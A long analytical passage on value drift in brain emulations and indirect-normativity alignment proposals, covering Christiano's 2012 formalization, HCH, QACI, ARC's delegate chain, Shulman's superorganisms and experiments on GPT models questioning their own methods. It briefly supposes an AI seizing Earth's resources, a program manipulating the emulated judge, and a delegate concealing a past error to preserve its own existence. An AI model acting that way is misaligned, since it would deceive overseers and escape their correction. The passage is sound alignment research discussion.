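The commitment does the most harm if the young man was wrong. Suppose that by 50 he has seen other land grants end in debt and forced sales, and has concluded that the peasants would do better with a bank and a school. His wife hears a landowner explaining why he should keep his land. She can't easily tell whether he has learned something or has only grown used to being rich, and she has promised not to be persuaded by his reasons. If a change of heart would be corruption three times out of four, the promise is better than no promise on average, unless blocking a real improvement would do more than three times as much harm as permitting a corruption. For an emulation set to reflect for a thousand years, blocking an improvement could do great harm, since the reason for reflecting that long is that its first opinions might be mistaken.

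### Making the emulation more intelligent

Nobody would know what an increase in intelligence would do to an emulation's values, whereas everyone in the stories about Gandhi knows what the pills do. An emulation working on hard moral questions would have an obvious reason to want more intelligence, because a better mind would usually do more for *U*. But it could not predict in any detail what a much more intelligent successor would conclude, because if it could, it could already reach those conclusions itself.

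An edit might damage the emulation, for instance if enlarging its working memory also weakened its response to other people's distress. It might also leave the emulation's motives intact and let it understand better arguments, so that it changed its mind as people do during an education. The earlier self would regret the first change and probably endorse the second. But both could happen at about the same time, and the edited emulation would be clever enough to defend either.

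*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* takes an optimistic view of enhancing living people by linking their brains to computers, and much of its reasoning would also apply to emulations. The post argues that people can observe their own motives, which gives them more control over how their values change than an AI company has over the system it trains. If introspection improves along with intelligence, values should become more stable. To preserve introspection, the proposed device would convert its signals back into ordinary brain activity every few layers, so that the person could still notice them. The first candidates would be people with long records of helping others and good references from friends and relatives. Enhancing them in groups would reduce the risk of one mind changing in strange ways on its own.

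The post reports no experiments on enhanced people. It uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, to mean roughly a tendency to secure a long reflection for humanity with as little interference in culture as possible. A person could keep that tendency and still change most of her other values. Better introspection could also make things worse, because someone who understands her guilt well enough to strengthen it can also switch it off when it becomes inconvenient. By its own account, the post has no tools for dealing with harmful patterns that are hard to predict.

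In the comments, one reader listed precautions for minds that improve themselves, including uploads. Such a mind should replace small parts one at a time instead of building a new mind from scratch, and it should leave an earlier version behind to examine the result and undo it if necessary. The reader also guessed that many, perhaps most, successes would involve a mind that kept a promise. As it grew, a merely kind mind might decide that it could do more good by creating new beings and using existing people's resources for them, but a promise to help existing people would give it a reason not to.

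Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, worries about what will happen when a whole society can edit its wants. He imagines superintelligent AI systems that faithfully do what people want, in a world where drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants can change what people want. He compares this to mounting a weathervane on a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. Most people might approve of each change after careful thought, as each Gandhi approves of the next pill, and the final values might still have almost nothing in common with the original ones. A critic replied that new facts should change only people's means, not their ultimate ends, so an AI loyal to those ends would notice the drift and stop it. This reply assumes that people keep means and ends separate, which the woman who grew fond of her drive to the supermarket did not do. A society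 of emulations would face the problem sooner than the society Dearnaley imagines, because emulations could edit themselves without brain implants.

### Stepping back from the task

A mind might also lose a value simply by examining it. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in language models in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its immediate task at the bottom. A competent agent sometimes has to step back from a method that isn't working, return to the aim above it and choose another method. They suggest that an agent would ideally step back exactly when rethinking some level of the stack, given everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that applied this rule at every level would also re-examine its highest aims whenever doing so would change its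 priorities. If it had behaved well only because it had never questioned those aims, it might start to behave differently. For example, an emulated economist who had spent forty years studying the best way to reduce poverty might one day ask why she was working on poverty at all.

The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one, the researchers gave the models quadratic equations and told them to start by factoring, which would not work. They interrupted the models at intervals and asked whether it was time to try another method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, roughly as the rule predicts, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In a separate test, which also included two newer versions of GPT-4, the models had to find the best of three levers with random payouts. The results showed no obvious trend with capability.

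The researchers also asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, searched the answers for circles like the one with the three cities, and asked the models whether to remove them. GPT-4 had fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike it, chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question.

Lucassen and colleagues call these results very preliminary. Different ways of asking whether to change method produced quite different answers, and the researchers chose one of those ways arbitrarily. Both main models are now several generations old. The card experiment also has limited bearing on values, because it doesn't test whether a model would give up an end. The aim in Dominion is to win, so a circular ranking of cards is a mistake by the player's own standards, and a model that corrects it is improving its means to a fixed end.

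The reasoning behind the experiments is more persuasive than the results. Skill at long tasks includes skill at questioning one's own assumptions, and it is hard to see how a mind could have that skill and never apply it to its values. Such questioning would be an unwelcome side effect in a language model used to write software, but anyone who set an emulation to work on ethics for centuries would be asking it to question its values.

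### Edits that pass the tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "alignment drift hypothesis" for a danger that arises when developers repeatedly modify an AI system and check it with the same unreliable tests. A small calculation with invented numbers (not Redwood's) shows how such a process could go wrong in an emulation.

Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 proposed edits would damage something the emulation cares about. A test catches 18 of the 20 and passes all 980 harmless edits, so 2 of every 982 accepted edits do damage. The chance that none of the accepted edits has done damage is 82 percent after 100 edits and 13 percent after 1,000.

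| How the emulation checks its edits | Chance of no damage after 1,000 accepted edits |
|---|---|
| One test | 13% |
| The same test, run twice | 13% |
| Two independent tests, equally good | 82% |
| One test, with rejected edits reworked until they pass | 0.03% |

Running the test again doesn't help, because a fixed test misses the same faults each time. A second test helps a lot if it misses different faults. The last row assumes that the emulation reworks the 18 rejected edits, making 12 harmless and leaving 6 with their fault in a form the test can't detect. Reworking rejected edits is sensible engineering, but here it raises the number of damaging edits from 2 to 8 in every 1,000.

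The calculation treats all damage as equally bad and assumes that no edit ever repairs an earlier one. The second assumption may be close to true. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a system trying to balance two values has an easier time if it drops one of them, and that the dropped value is unlikely to come back. For example, a mind that no longer cares about loyalty has little reason to want its loyalty restored.

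Ambitious self-improvement would require much better tests. To have a 99 percent chance of making a billion edits without damage, an emulation could accept a risk of only about one in 100 billion per edit. No human judgement is that reliable. A mathematical proof might be, but someone would first have to define the emulation's values precisely enough to prove anything about them. Also, if a mind trusts its successor because the successor will act only on what it can prove, the mind must assume that everything its own proof system proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent proof system of the usual kind can prove this about itself. Given these obstacles, a cautious emulation might settle for a few dozen edits.

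The emulation would also have to decide what to compare each new version with. If it judged its own edits, each accepted edit could alter its judgment, as each pill could alter Gandhi's. An outside test that compared every version with the original and rejected anything below 95 percent of the starting level would stop Gandhi at the sixth pill. Applied to a slaveholder's belief in slavery, the same test would stop him from becoming an abolitionist. The reader who listed precautions for self-improving minds wanted some version of the mind to be able to revise the checking procedure, because a fixed one would eventually become a pointless formality, but this could let the checks drift too.

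### From AI systems to emulations

Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to write their goals down explicitly and then protect the record. An emulated brain starts with no such record. The emulation could write one and check itself against it, but that record would have the same gaps as the diary discussed earlier.

An emulation would have an advantage over most AI systems because it would start with human motives and be attached to some of them. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with curiosity in If Anyone Builds It. An AI that began with an impulse to explore might come to see it as a crude substitute for calculating the value of information, and delete the impulse. A person who could make the same calculation would probably keep her curiosity because she likes being curious. An emulation would presumably feel the same, at least until an edit changed what it liked.

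Small changes that imperfect tests miss can add up in any mind that is edited repeatedly. AI developers can hardly avoid repeated edits, because training is how they make a system useful. An emulation of a competent adult, however, could do useful work without any edits. Its operators could withhold the editing tools and accept that it would reflect with no more than human intelligence. It would still learn, remember and be persuaded, so its values could change in all the ways that a living person's do.

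## One emulated person with unlimited computing power: Christiano's 2012 proposal

In 2012 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined an emulated person who would start out alone, with unlimited computing power and as much time to think as she liked. A powerful AI would take its goal from whatever she eventually decided.

### Indirect normativity

The proposal is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI whose values depend on what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. A direct specification might tell the AI to make people happy, and its designers would have to hope that happiness was the right goal and that they had defined it correctly. An indirect specification is like a will that divides the estate "as my sister thinks fair". The writer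 doesn't need to know what the sister will decide, but must identify her unambiguously and have good reason to trust her.

The best-known example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky described those conditions in ordinary English, whereas Christiano wanted a mathematically precise goal.

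### From brain data to a number

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, built this goal from three parts, called H, T and U.

H is a model of one person's brain. Researchers would record her brain's inputs and outputs, add data from brain scans, and store everything as one long string of digits. Many programs could print that string, and H is, roughly, the simplest of them. A standard way to make "simplest" exact is to give a program *L* bits long the weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so that every extra 10 bits divide the weight by 1,024. A program that lists the recorded digits is about as long as the recording. If the recording is long enough, a program that describes how her brain produced the digits will be much shorter and get almost all the weight.

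One supporter of the idea admitted that it was unclear how to separate the person from the rest of the world. The shortest program might describe the whole laboratory, with her as one part of it. Minds may also be so fragile that a slightly wrong model of her would think quite differently. Christiano replied that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and the data rule it out. But faults that take centuries to appear would not show up in the data.

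T is the environment, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed. A formal description of a programming language such as Python, with no limit on memory, would be enough to define it. She reads a simulated screen and types on a simulated keyboard. In simplified form, if *s* is the state of her mind, *x* what she sees and *y* what she types, then

(*s*′, *y*) = H(*s*, *x*) and *x*′ = T(*y*)

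where *s*′ is her state a moment later, *x*′ is what the screen shows next, and T remembers everything she has typed so far. Nobody could build T, but a mathematical definition can refer to it anyway. The two rules fix everything she would ever think and type, including the number that she finally submits. That number, say between 0 and 1, is U, and the AI's goal is to make it as high as possible.

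U is already fixed, like the thousandth digit of pi, but the emulated person can still make it depend on the AI's conduct. She can use T to simulate the real world, watch what the AI does there, and choose a high number if it treats people well or a low one if it treats them badly. One participant in the debate compared the arrangement to a trade. She cares about our world but can influence it only through the number, which is all the AI cares about, so she offers a high number in return for the AI using its power in our world well. The trade works only if the AI's decision theory has it treat its own conduct as affecting a calculation that nobody is running.

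Christiano's design leaves some room for moral views that don't judge everything by its outcomes, even though the emulated person expresses her judgment as a single number. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post by a writer who leans toward consequentialism, objects that the proposal takes consequentialism for granted because outcomes are what computers can optimise. But the emulated person could choose to submit a high number only if the AI had replaced itself with a different sort of agent, such as one that keeps promises whatever the outcome.

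### Reasoning about an answer without computing it

The AI never has to run H or T. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2<sup>100</sup>, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians still know a good deal about it. For example, the prime number theorem implies that about one whole number in 880 billion billion billion below that limit is prime.

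No such theorem exists for people, but people predict one another all the time. Almost anyone would bet that a decent woman, however long she thought, would not want an AI to torture everybody. Christiano hoped that an AI able to reason as well as we do could make the same prediction.

Its uncertainty could also make it cautious. Suppose the AI is choosing between putting everyone on a harmless pleasure drug and protecting people while it learns more about what she would conclude. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would decide only pleasure matters and a 40 percent chance that she would decide freedom matters too. With invented values of U, its choice looks like this:

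| Plan | U if only pleasure matters | U if freedom matters too | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Protect people and learn more | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

The AI protects people, although it thinks the drug would probably score higher.

An AI could get this reasoning wrong. One critic imagined giving it only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the data. The definition would still pick out the same woman, because an unlimited search could find the data that match the code, but the AI could learn nothing about her from it. So a goal can be precise and still give the AI no guidance. Christiano suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that it could even formulate the question, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally.

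Other participants worried that an AI might seize the Earth's resources to work out U before it understood that she would object, or might influence her through her own thoughts about it. The usual answers were that an AI capable of taking over should also foresee her objection, and that she should ignore the AI until she understood it well enough to study it safely.

Christiano claimed that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal he could call "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. When he announced the work, he said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal at least lets people state their objections precisely. Many of the objections concerned the woman at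 the keyboard, and they would still apply if the AI predicted her perfectly.

### Years in a box

One reader compared the scheme to a kidnapping. Someone locks you in a box and tells you to spend the rest of your life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. You might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A copy of your brain in the same situation would feel the same. The reader saw no easy remedy. Nobody knows how to remove resentment or boredom from a brain, entertainment might distract you or change your values, and if the simulation ended as soon as you answered, you might think mostly about your approaching death.

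Christiano replied that the comparison left out the unlimited computer. Early on, the person would probably build herself extremely pleasant surroundings and create a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

This is a good answer to boredom and loneliness. Resentment is also less likely if she volunteered, because she would wake up knowing what she had agreed to and why. She would still have to get through the time before the surroundings existed, with only a keyboard and a screen. Evidence from polar stations and prisons suggests many people could stand a few weeks of that, although it comes from people who still had bodies, meals and at least occasional company.

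The reply also requires her to design the conditions that will shape her own thinking, and to do so at the start, when she knows least about how they will affect her.

### Early choices with late effects

The same reader suspected the process would be chaotic, meaning small differences at the start could produce large ones at the end. Each decision about her surroundings would affect the next, and making a whole world for herself might change her character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. Twenty early yes-or-no decisions allow just over a million (2<sup>20</sup>) different histories. She might make some of those decisions because she was tired or one option came to mind first.

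A critic of coherent extrapolated volition had raised a similar problem earlier. Someone's mood when she hears an argument can affect whether she trusts it, and the arguments she trusts affect how she judges later ones.

Some of the choices come before she wakes up. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should include hunger. Its author is less generous and thinks less clearly when hungry, so leaving it out might help. But people care about the hungry partly because they know what hunger is like. The model could also include hunger but let her make decisions only after meals. The author thinks best on walks or lying face down on a couch, so the model might need to simulate legs and a couch too. Whoever settles these details influences the moral conclusions, probably without being able to tell in which direction.

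The reader who raised the problem of chaos allowed that the result might still be "good enough". This is plausible if the histories differ mainly in details, as two good doctors might treat a patient differently and both cure her. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers a stronger reply, that the right values might stand out so clearly that almost any careful thinker would eventually find them, but judges this too uncertain to bet the future on, though possible. In the toy model from the first section, people who started at −0.05 and +0.05 ended up at opposite ends of the scale. If any important moral question works like that, a bad mood in the first week could determine the answer.

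Even a modest error might matter more here than in ordinary life, because a powerful AI would act on her final number everywhere at once.

### Temptation and delay

A person with total control of her environment could also stimulate her own pleasure centres or surround herself with things made to please her. The reader thought this might begin innocently, with her creating an attractive companion because she is lonely. She might then improve the companion, and after a while have little reason to return to moral philosophy.

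Delay by itself would do no harm, because her years are part of a mathematical definition and no time passes in the real world while she enjoys herself. It would do harm if she never returned, since she would then never submit a number, or if she returned with different values. After ten thousand years among companions designed to agree with her, she might find real people irritating and not much worth protecting.

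The reader suggested testing such schemes under good conditions to see whether they passed basic sanity checks. Researchers could learn something by giving a volunteer a comfortable room and a hard question for a month, but they could not give her unlimited computing power, so the test would leave out the main source of temptation.

She could also fail by making a typing mistake that started a program that never finished. The computer might then never respond, and she might never submit anything. Another reader asked why she couldn't stop the program, as people do on ordinary computers. Christiano answered that the designers could set a limit, for example by stopping any program that would take more than a million years on an ordinary machine. But she would eventually need to run programs with no such limit, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will finish. A third participant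 proposed keeping the limit and adding an instruction that always reports correctly whether a program would finish. An imaginary computer could carry out that instruction, though no real one could. Adding it would make her environment harder for the AI to reason about.

### Creating and governing other minds

A critic also objected that creating the community in Christiano's reply would be far too hard for one person. The emulated person would have to emulate people who did not yet exist in her world, organise them so that they worked well together, and keep their values from drifting, while also keeping her own from drifting.

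The easiest companions for the emulated person to make would be copies of herself, and at first she would know what they valued. But they would share her blind spots, and their values might drift the same way as hers. People unlike her would be better at noticing her mistakes. She might have to simulate whole worlds to find suitable people, and she would then be responsible for strangers who had never agreed to take part.

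Her tools could be dangerous too. With unlimited computing power, she could solve a problem by running every possible short program until one produced a good answer. Some of those programs might be intelligent and have goals of their own. If one persuaded her to submit a number that served its own goals, the AI in the real world would work for a mind that nobody had chosen. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the debate, therefore thought that the starting conditions should be simple and that most of the effort should go into safeguards that encourage good research and keep unsafe AI out of the simulated world.

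The emulated person would be sensible to do very little at first. She could save a copy of herself, make a few more copies, and spend some years with them studying how groups stay honest before creating anyone else. Whether she did so would depend on her temperament. Christiano later moved to a design made of many short steps, which depends much less on what happens to any one person over a long life.

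### Finding out that one is hypothetical

Christiano himself raised an unusual objection. Real computers have limited power, so a person using an unlimited one would soon work out that she was in a hypothetical situation. He said that discovering this about himself would change his views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals.

If she came to believe that hypothetical people like her matter as much as anyone, she might refuse to simulate Earth, because the simulation would contain all the wars and famines of the original. Another reader thought no moral person would create such a world. But she needs the simulation to see what the AI is doing on Earth, so refusing could leave her unable to judge it. If she came to believe instead that hypothetical people don't matter, she might create and delete them casually, and after a few centuries of doing so she might become careless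 about suffering in general.

It is hard to say whether either change would count as drift. Her original might well agree that anyone who learned that she was hypothetical should rethink her views about hypothetical people, and in that sense the original would endorse the change. But the original and the people who would have to live with the result are not hypothetical, so a conclusion that was reasonable for the emulated woman could be wrong for them.

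Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, pointed to a related problem with selfishness. If people's considered values turn out to be largely selfish, the emulated woman might tell the AI to benefit her and her companions, and not her original or anybody else outside the simulation. Her values would not have drifted, since both women want what is good for "me", but the word would now refer to someone else. Dai thought that other forms of indirect normativity would also have trouble with this. Christiano later mentioned selfishness and learning that one is in a simulation as ways an idealisation might unavoidably distort the person it is meant to idealise.

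### Judgment outside familiar situations

Several of these objections are special cases of a more general argument that Dai made later. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately found or altered to cause errors. An image classifier may label a school bus an ostrich after changes too small for a person to see. Dai saw no reason to expect human moral judgment to be free of similar problems. People acquire it in a narrow range of situations, and in very different ones it might give essentially random answers. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter version, which compares a person to a badly designed AI that has passed certain tests "for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

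Dai worried mainly about AI systems that give people too much power too quickly, invent irresistible new addictions, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano's emulated woman could do all this to herself. Suppose that one false moral argument in a million would fool her completely. If she met 10,000 false arguments in an ordinary lifetime, the chance that any of them would fool her is about 1 percent. If she had her computer generate a billion false arguments and show her the most convincing, about a thousand would fool her, and those would be at the top of the list. The numbers are invented, but anyone who searches a huge set of arguments for the ones she finds most persuasive runs this risk.

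One participant replied that gut feeling protects people from bad theories. If a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, most people will sense that the theory is wrong. Dai answered that instincts, too, come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined someone playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. The player couldn't tell by instinct whether it would be wrong to turn the game off. Leaving it on might also be wrong, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

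Dai came to think that instinct and explicit reasoning check each other, and that confusion is a warning that they disagree. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as happens when people reason toward what they already want, or when people are so confident in one that they override the other. Another researcher was more hopeful, because explicit reasoning has worked well in many situations that our ancestors never faced. That is true of physics and engineering, where experiments expose mistakes. In ethics, instinct is often the only available test of a theory, so it matters more if instinct fails.

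A sceptic asked how a woman's judgment about conscious game creatures could be wrong by her own standard if that judgment is part of her values. Dai said he had no definitive answer, but suggested that some values are less arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood from familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems more truly hers than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. An answer that her mind produces more or less at random in an alien situation is more like the value produced by the cosmic ray. The sceptic thought that people faced with something completely alien would be indifferent, not random. Indifference would be the safer failure, but people often answer questions they don't understand.

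As a precaution, the emulated person could be kept in familiar surroundings and introduced to strange things slowly, but she might then lack experiences that she needs. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he agreed to undergo it, and he quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was unpleasant, so the experience taught him something that a description had not. Christiano replied to this kind of objection that an idealised person can choose any experience she thinks would improve her views, whereas in real life people have to deal with strange situations before they are ready. But she still has to realise that an experience is missing. Hitchens tried waterboarding because other people offered to do it to him, and in a world that the emulated woman had built herself, someone would have to be willing to make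 her such an offer.

Philosophy could also take her far from her starting values, without any strange experiences. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that some of our values are undermined by the way natural selection shaped them. For example, parents who favoured their own children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not favouring them was right. A debunker concludes that our strong feeling that it is right is poor evidence that it is. Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires dealing carefully with such arguments.

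Someone who spent centuries on ethics would meet such arguments. If she accepted one, she might give up her special concern for her family, then her loyalty to friends, and eventually her preference for human beings over other possible minds. Her earlier self might approve of these changes if the arguments are sound and she came to understand them. But each step would feel the same to her if the arguments were false and had fooled her.

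### Porter's outsourcing objection

Mitchell Porter, another participant in the debate, thought the approach avoided the real work. In his view, it assumed that someone could make a working model of a researcher and have the model solve the problem the researcher had failed to solve. He compared this to dealing with global warming by building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on global warming. He also expected nonhuman AI to exist before anyone knew enough to emulate a human brain.

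Porter wanted researchers to study human values directly. They would find out how people make decisions, work out which parts of the process are essential, and improve it by people's own standards for judging decisions. An AI would then adopt the improved version. As a simple case, he imagined designing an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Researchers would start by working out how the worm decides what to do. He saw no fundamental reason to treat humans differently, although he accepted that humans would be far harder.

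Supporters replied that the scheme did not depend on uploading anybody first. It specifies a goal that an AI with modest hardware could begin to reason about at once. This answers Porter's point about timing, at least if the AI can learn enough about the woman from the data it has. Christiano also favored delegating because he thought humanity faced a threat of catastrophe, and that people in that position should concentrate on surviving and leave what philosophy they could to someone with more time. Another supporter said he would gladly switch to the direct approach if Porter could show how to make progress on it, but at the time he saw a way forward only on the indirect one.

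The argument that more time would help is strong for problems where time is what people lack. A mathematician could use fifty more years to finish a proof because she can recognise a correct step when she finds one, but in ethics people disagree about what a correct step would look like. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises this objection to teaching an AI good methods instead of good values, since philosophers have not agreed on a method either. The emulated woman would have to choose a method herself, and a bad choice early on could spoil the centuries of reflection that followed. The researchers in Porter's programme would face the same difficulty in deciding which parts of human decision-making were essential, but they could argue about it in public and correct one another.

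Whether delegation works also depends on the person chosen. The supporter who hoped for progress on the indirect approach worried that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how he could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Christiano's answer was mostly about how intelligent the AI would need to be to understand the scheme. An examiner could test a candidate's reasoning, patience and knowledge of philosophy, but it is much harder to test whether, four hundred years in and surrounded by minds she had created, she could recognise a mistake she had made in the first decade.

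## Restarting from a saved copy: short spells of thought instead of one long life

Christiano's 2012 proposal requires one emulated woman to stay sane, honest and attentive for centuries. It would be easier to end each spell of thinking after an hour or a day, start again from a saved copy of her mind, and give the new copy whatever the last one found out. Each copy would then have little time to become bored, bitter or strange.

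### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave an economic reason for restarting emulations from saved copies. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An employer could therefore save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for each short job. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and use the computer for the next one. Shulman thought this might increase an emulation's output several times over in jobs that take less than about an hour.

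The same method could keep values steady. Before relying on a saved state, the operators could put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while watching the software directly. Every later copy would begin with the tested motives and would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change them. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

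Each restart resets the whole mind, including its memories, and only the finished work carries over. But if an emulation has to learn a subject before a longer job, the operators take a new snapshot after the learning and copy that one. Any change in its values during the learning then becomes part of the new starting point. Shulman also imagined teaching thousands of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. After many generations, the template could differ a good deal from the mind people first decided to trust.

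Shulman expected the method to matter for politics as well as work. A government could copy one saved state billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, with perhaps one official for every other resident. Such officials could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal constitution, but he warned that they could also maintain an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Two powers that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, and regularly restore the inspectors to their saved states so that they took no secrets home.

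### HCH: a person who consults copies of himself

Christiano's version arranges short spells of thought as a tree. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, he imagined a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. Asking the machine is like asking a copy of oneself, who can ask further copies. The whole process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

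Suppose a man wants to know whether to ban a new drug. He could ask one copy of himself what the medical trials found and another whether a state may protect adults from themselves, and each copy could split its question among further copies. Every copy starts as the same man with the same memories. Only questions and answers pass between copies.

Arranging copies in a tree allows a lot of thinking without a long series of handovers. If each person puts ten questions to ten new copies, down to a fifth level of copies who ask none, the tree contains 111,111 people, including the man at the top. If each works for a day, they do about 300 years of thinking in total, yet no answer is handed up more than five times. However, the copies at the bottom see only a fragment of the problem and may not know why anyone wants the answer.

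Christiano considered HCH the best precise model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic". One reader of his 2018 repost pointed out that the definition refers to itself, so several patterns of answers may satisfy it, and some could be weird. For example, a message might be so persuasive that anyone who reads it sends it back. If every machine in the tree returned that message, every copy would repeat it, and each machine would be imitating its copy perfectly, as the definition requires. Limiting the depth of the tree removes this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have no machine and must think for themselves. But one of those copies could still invent such a message and send it upward.

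### QACI: one day, many times over

Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, devised a scheme that runs the spells one after another, called QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It begins with one real day. An AI that has not yet begun to pursue any goal sends its user a large file of random text. The user thinks about the file until evening and sends back an answer.

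The AI then works out what she would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a mathematical definition of human values. That answer becomes the file for a second imagined day, in which she tries to improve on it. The chain continues until one of her answers opens with a set phrase meaning she has finished. The AI adopts the definition that follows the phrase as its goal.

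Every imagined day starts from the same morning, with the user and her surroundings reset, and only the file carries over. The file can be as long as she likes and can contain working programs, so she can pass on tools as well as notes to later versions of herself. The AI cannot gain by manipulating her, because the real day was over before the AI had a goal. Leake also suggested longer intervals, several users, and fifty chains with different opening prompts, followed by one more chain to combine their results. Leake and Persson later wrote the scheme out in mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, including what they believed were most of the critical details.

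On the real day the file contained noise, so a user who finds a letter from herself in it can infer that her day is imaginary. Christiano's emulated woman would make the same discovery once and then live with it for centuries. The user in QACI makes it every morning, but it can affect her only until evening unless she writes about it in the file.

### ARC's chain of delegates

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is mainly about getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows about the effects of its actions. An appendix sketches how people could use these truthful answers to give the AI a goal. A woman who cannot judge a future a thousand years off can still judge which of two possible versions of herself tomorrow she would rather trust. She will probably choose one who has eaten over one who has missed a meal.

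The version she chooses then chooses a delegate for the following day, and so on for a very long time. The last delegate judges the AI's possible actions. The AI predicts the choices, so nobody has to wait for them. At any step, the woman can also delegate to someone wiser than herself or to a machine.

ARC's design has short spells but no resets. Each delegate is normally the same woman a day older, with all her memories, and she hands the authority to choose to the next. Her brain can therefore drift as it would in ordinary life. ARC acknowledged that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong, but called the risk essentially inevitable, since people already depend on such a "bucket brigade" when they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. That is true, but a thousand years has more than twelve times as many daily steps as an 80-year life, which has about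 29,000.

In a discussion of the report, Christiano explained why he had moved away from his 2012 version. His main concern was that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the hypothetical people in the 2012 version live very differently from real people, so they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. In the new version, the AI only has to make predictions about people who live in the real world under its protection. Ideally, he wanted the predicted people to be indistinguishable from the real ones, so that none would conclude that she existed only to settle the AI's goal.

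He saw a remaining difficulty, which was that a delegate might realise something in her past had gone wrong and keep quiet, because if she reported it, the AI would choose a different future and she would never exist. But the design requires less of its delegates than the 2012 version required of the emulated woman. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* explains that the aim is an AI that gives people time and safety to work out for themselves what they want.

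### Where the drift goes

Resetting a brain does not prevent changes in what one copy passes to the next. Suppose that on the first day the woman writes, "Break a promise only to save a life." A month later, a copy short of space summarises this as "only to prevent serious harm". A year after that, another copy writes "when breaking it does more good than harm", which she takes to be the same idea. Each copy started with the same brain and thought her summary was fair, but the rule now permits breaking promises in many more cases than the original did.

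The copies would have to summarise their notes. If each day's copy adds 5,000 words, and a fresh copy reads 250 words a minute for eight hours, reading the first 24 days of notes takes her whole working day. After a thousand years, the notes would run to about 1.8 billion words and take her more than 40 years to read. Somebody has to choose the few pages she sees, and those choices influence her conclusions more than any single argument in the archive.

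Institutions can change in the same way. If the copies divide the work among committees, with rules about who checks what, each morning's fresh copy joins an organisation that is thousands of days old. She has her original values, but has to rely on the organisation's own explanation of its practices.

Covering a thousand years in one-day spells takes about 365,000 handovers. If each handover has a chance *p* of introducing a lasting corruption, the chance of getting through *n* handovers without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table gives the results for spells of different lengths.

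| Length of spell | Handovers in 1,000 years | Intact if 1 in 10,000 corrupts | Intact if 1 in a million corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8.8 million | practically 0 | 0.02% |
| One day | 365,000 | practically 0 | 69% |
| One week | 52,000 | 0.5% | 95% |
| One month | 12,000 | 30% | 99% |
| One year | 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |

The error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table also makes long spells look better than they are, because it is based on the assumption that a year's work is as easy to hand over as an hour's, and it leaves out changes in the copy during her spell. A copy who has worked alone for a year may have changed more than her notes show, since she writes them herself. The best length would balance the risk of handover errors against the risk of the copy changing, and might be weeks or months for a mind that tolerates isolation well.

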